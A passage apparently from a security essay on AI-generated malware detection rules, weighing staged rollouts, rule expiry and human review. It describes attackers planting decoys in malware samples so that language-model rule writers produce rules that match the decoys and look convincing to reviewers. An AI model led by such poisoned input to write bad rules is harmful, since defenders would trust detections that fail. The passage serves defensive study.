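Nobody had attacked CrowdStrike, and the crash struck machines of every kind. A staged rollout is less likely to catch a rule aimed at one hospital. If the vendor picks 1% of its customers at random for the first stage, there is a 99% chance that the hospital isn't among them. The rule would then look safe at that stage, and most likely at the next one too. Alert-only trials at each customer would protect the hospital better.

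### Expiry dates

A rule with an expiry date stops working unless someone renews it. This limits how long a forgotten bad rule can block a legitimate program. Expiry dates also suit rules that list an attacker's domains or IP addresses. Rehman and colleagues note that these rules lose coverage when attackers move to new domains or addresses.

Deleting every old rule, however, would discard some that still work. When Rehman and colleagues ran a public collection of expert rules on their malware, the rules that matched dated from 2010 to 2026. A safer policy is to retest a rule when it expires and remove it only if it fails. A rule may match nothing because the malware is no longer in use, the attacker has stopped including a decoy, or the feature never existed. The team needs a recent sample to tell these cases apart. The attacker may also have planted new decoys in any samples used to write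 a replacement.

### Review by people

ADÉ's rules go to a reviewer for approval, as a human engineer's would. The Microsoft post also says that people should validate complex detections before deployment, but it bases this advice on the agents' low scores and gives no evidence of how well reviewers find bad rules. Rehman and colleagues report that *Beyond the Syntax* found practitioners want to see a rule run before they adopt it. Running a rule would expose one that doesn't work at all, but a rule built on a decoy would still run perfectly on the attacker's samples.

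The reviewer needs information that the model's summary may not contain. AutoSigma's second model judged a draft without any independent evidence about the attack, and a person who sees only the same report has the same problem. ADÉ's rules had more explanatory comments than most human-written rules. Comments make a rule easier to read, but one that describes a decoy as the attackers' campaign name would make a bad rule more convincing. A reviewer would learn more by checking, for each condition, whether the attack would still work without the feature it matches, and whether anything besides the attacker's material supports that answer.

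Automatic rule writers produce many rules, and reviewing them takes time. At five minutes each, the 13,998 rules that Gemini wrote in *Trident* would take one reviewer about 29 forty-hour weeks. Teams could fully review only the rules that block activity automatically or depend on a single report or group of samples, and leave the rest in alert-only mode.
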